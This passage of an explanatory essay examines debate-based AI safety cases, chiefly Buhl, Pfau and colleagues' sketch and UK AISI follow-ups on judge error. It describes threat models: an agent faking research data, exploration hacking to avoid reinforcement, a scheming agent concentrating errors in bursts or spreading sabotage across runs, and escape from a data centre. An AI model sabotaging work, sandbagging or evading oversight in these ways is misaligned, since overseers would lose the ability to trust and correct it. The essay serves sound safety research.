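SHA-256 is not literally a random oracle, but cryptographers can still say, precisely and truthfully, that a proof in the model excludes generic attacks, which treat the hash function as a black box. An analogy between people and polynomial-time algorithms supports less because it excludes no definite class of failures.

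The debate theorem can be read more precisely as the claim that an honest debater who plays optimally wins if the judge answers the last question correctly. In the debate about counting primes, the last question was whether 15 is prime, and people can answer that. For questions this easy, the premise about the judge may be true, which makes it more like a hardness assumption than an idealization. The premise of optimal play is still false of real systems.

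### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an argument would need if its main evidence were a theorem about training.

Their setting is an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent for its own AI research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by faking data. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

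1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in a debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Theory helps most with the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which would examine every argument and counterargument and put every final question to simulated human judges. M would take far too long to run. A proof should show that a debate between agents who play nearly optimally gives almost the same answer as M.

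No proof shows that M's answers are true. Some truths may rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument, such as a sense of which research ideas are promising. Some falsehoods may survive, for instance when a term changes its meaning between two parts of an argument that no judge sees together. The judges also have to be right often enough, and the models that simulate them have to be accurate. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answer is available, but warn that good results there may not extend to other fields. Their argument also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the judges' answers leave M's conclusion unchanged, but they leave the space for evidence of this blank.

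As with indifferentiability for hash functions, a theorem covers how the parts fit together, and people have to test the part inside. But the composition theorem for hash functions holds for every efficient attacker, whereas the theorem about M holds only for agents that play nearly optimally. Much of the argument therefore depends on the first claim, and a proof can support only part of that claim, that efficient agents with nearly optimal play exist.

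Whether training finds winning strategies is an open question. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a strategy that would win, so training never reinforces it. One possible check is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues have no reliable method yet and call this a major gap.

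For the third claim, the company keeps judging the agent's actions by debate and retraining it while it works. The fourth claim then rests on a probability calculation. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, of which one in 1,000 is bad on average. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. If the agent could spread its sabotage over ten runs, the chance would be about 54 per cent, so the company resets the data centre between runs.

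Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could. Independence between errors is a further assumption, and a scheming agent could violate it. An agent that makes no errors in 99 runs and 100 errors in the next can have the same average error rate, one in 1,000, as an agent whose errors are independent. Frequent retraining limits such bursts only if the debates catch the errors.

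Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They also restrict the argument to settings where a few errors cannot do great harm, because their third and fourth claims fail elsewhere.

### After the sketch

The researchers wanted the sketch to expose gaps that others could work on. UK AISI expected that many of them could become well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. Brown-Cohen and colleagues soon published prover–estimator debate, the protocol the sketch had relied on to avoid obfuscated arguments, with a proof that requires stability. One problem on a later UK AISI list is to reduce the computation the estimator needs, or prove that this can't be done.

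UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that human judges answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions, and he dictates the answer whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still works under any errors on up to a fraction ε of questions.

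It is hard to decide which questions a limit on human error should cover. If people err on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, debaters might learn to steer every debate into that 1 per cent. If the limit instead covers the questions that trained debaters raise, developers can see those questions but must still assume that the limit holds.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. The reply was that experts given more time sometimes produce better answers to check against. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, though this chooses ε for usefulness and not for safety.

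The commenter also objected that the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob might be able to mark all of them. If so, Alice would lose many debates in which she is right. That would make the protocol less useful but would not cause it to accept false claims.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases more broadly. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to write theirs after development, to justify deployment. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to a case built on tests of a finished model, because Buhl and colleagues choose the setting and training method to suit the argument. But they work through only one hazard, false research papers, and leave malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre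 to separate arguments.
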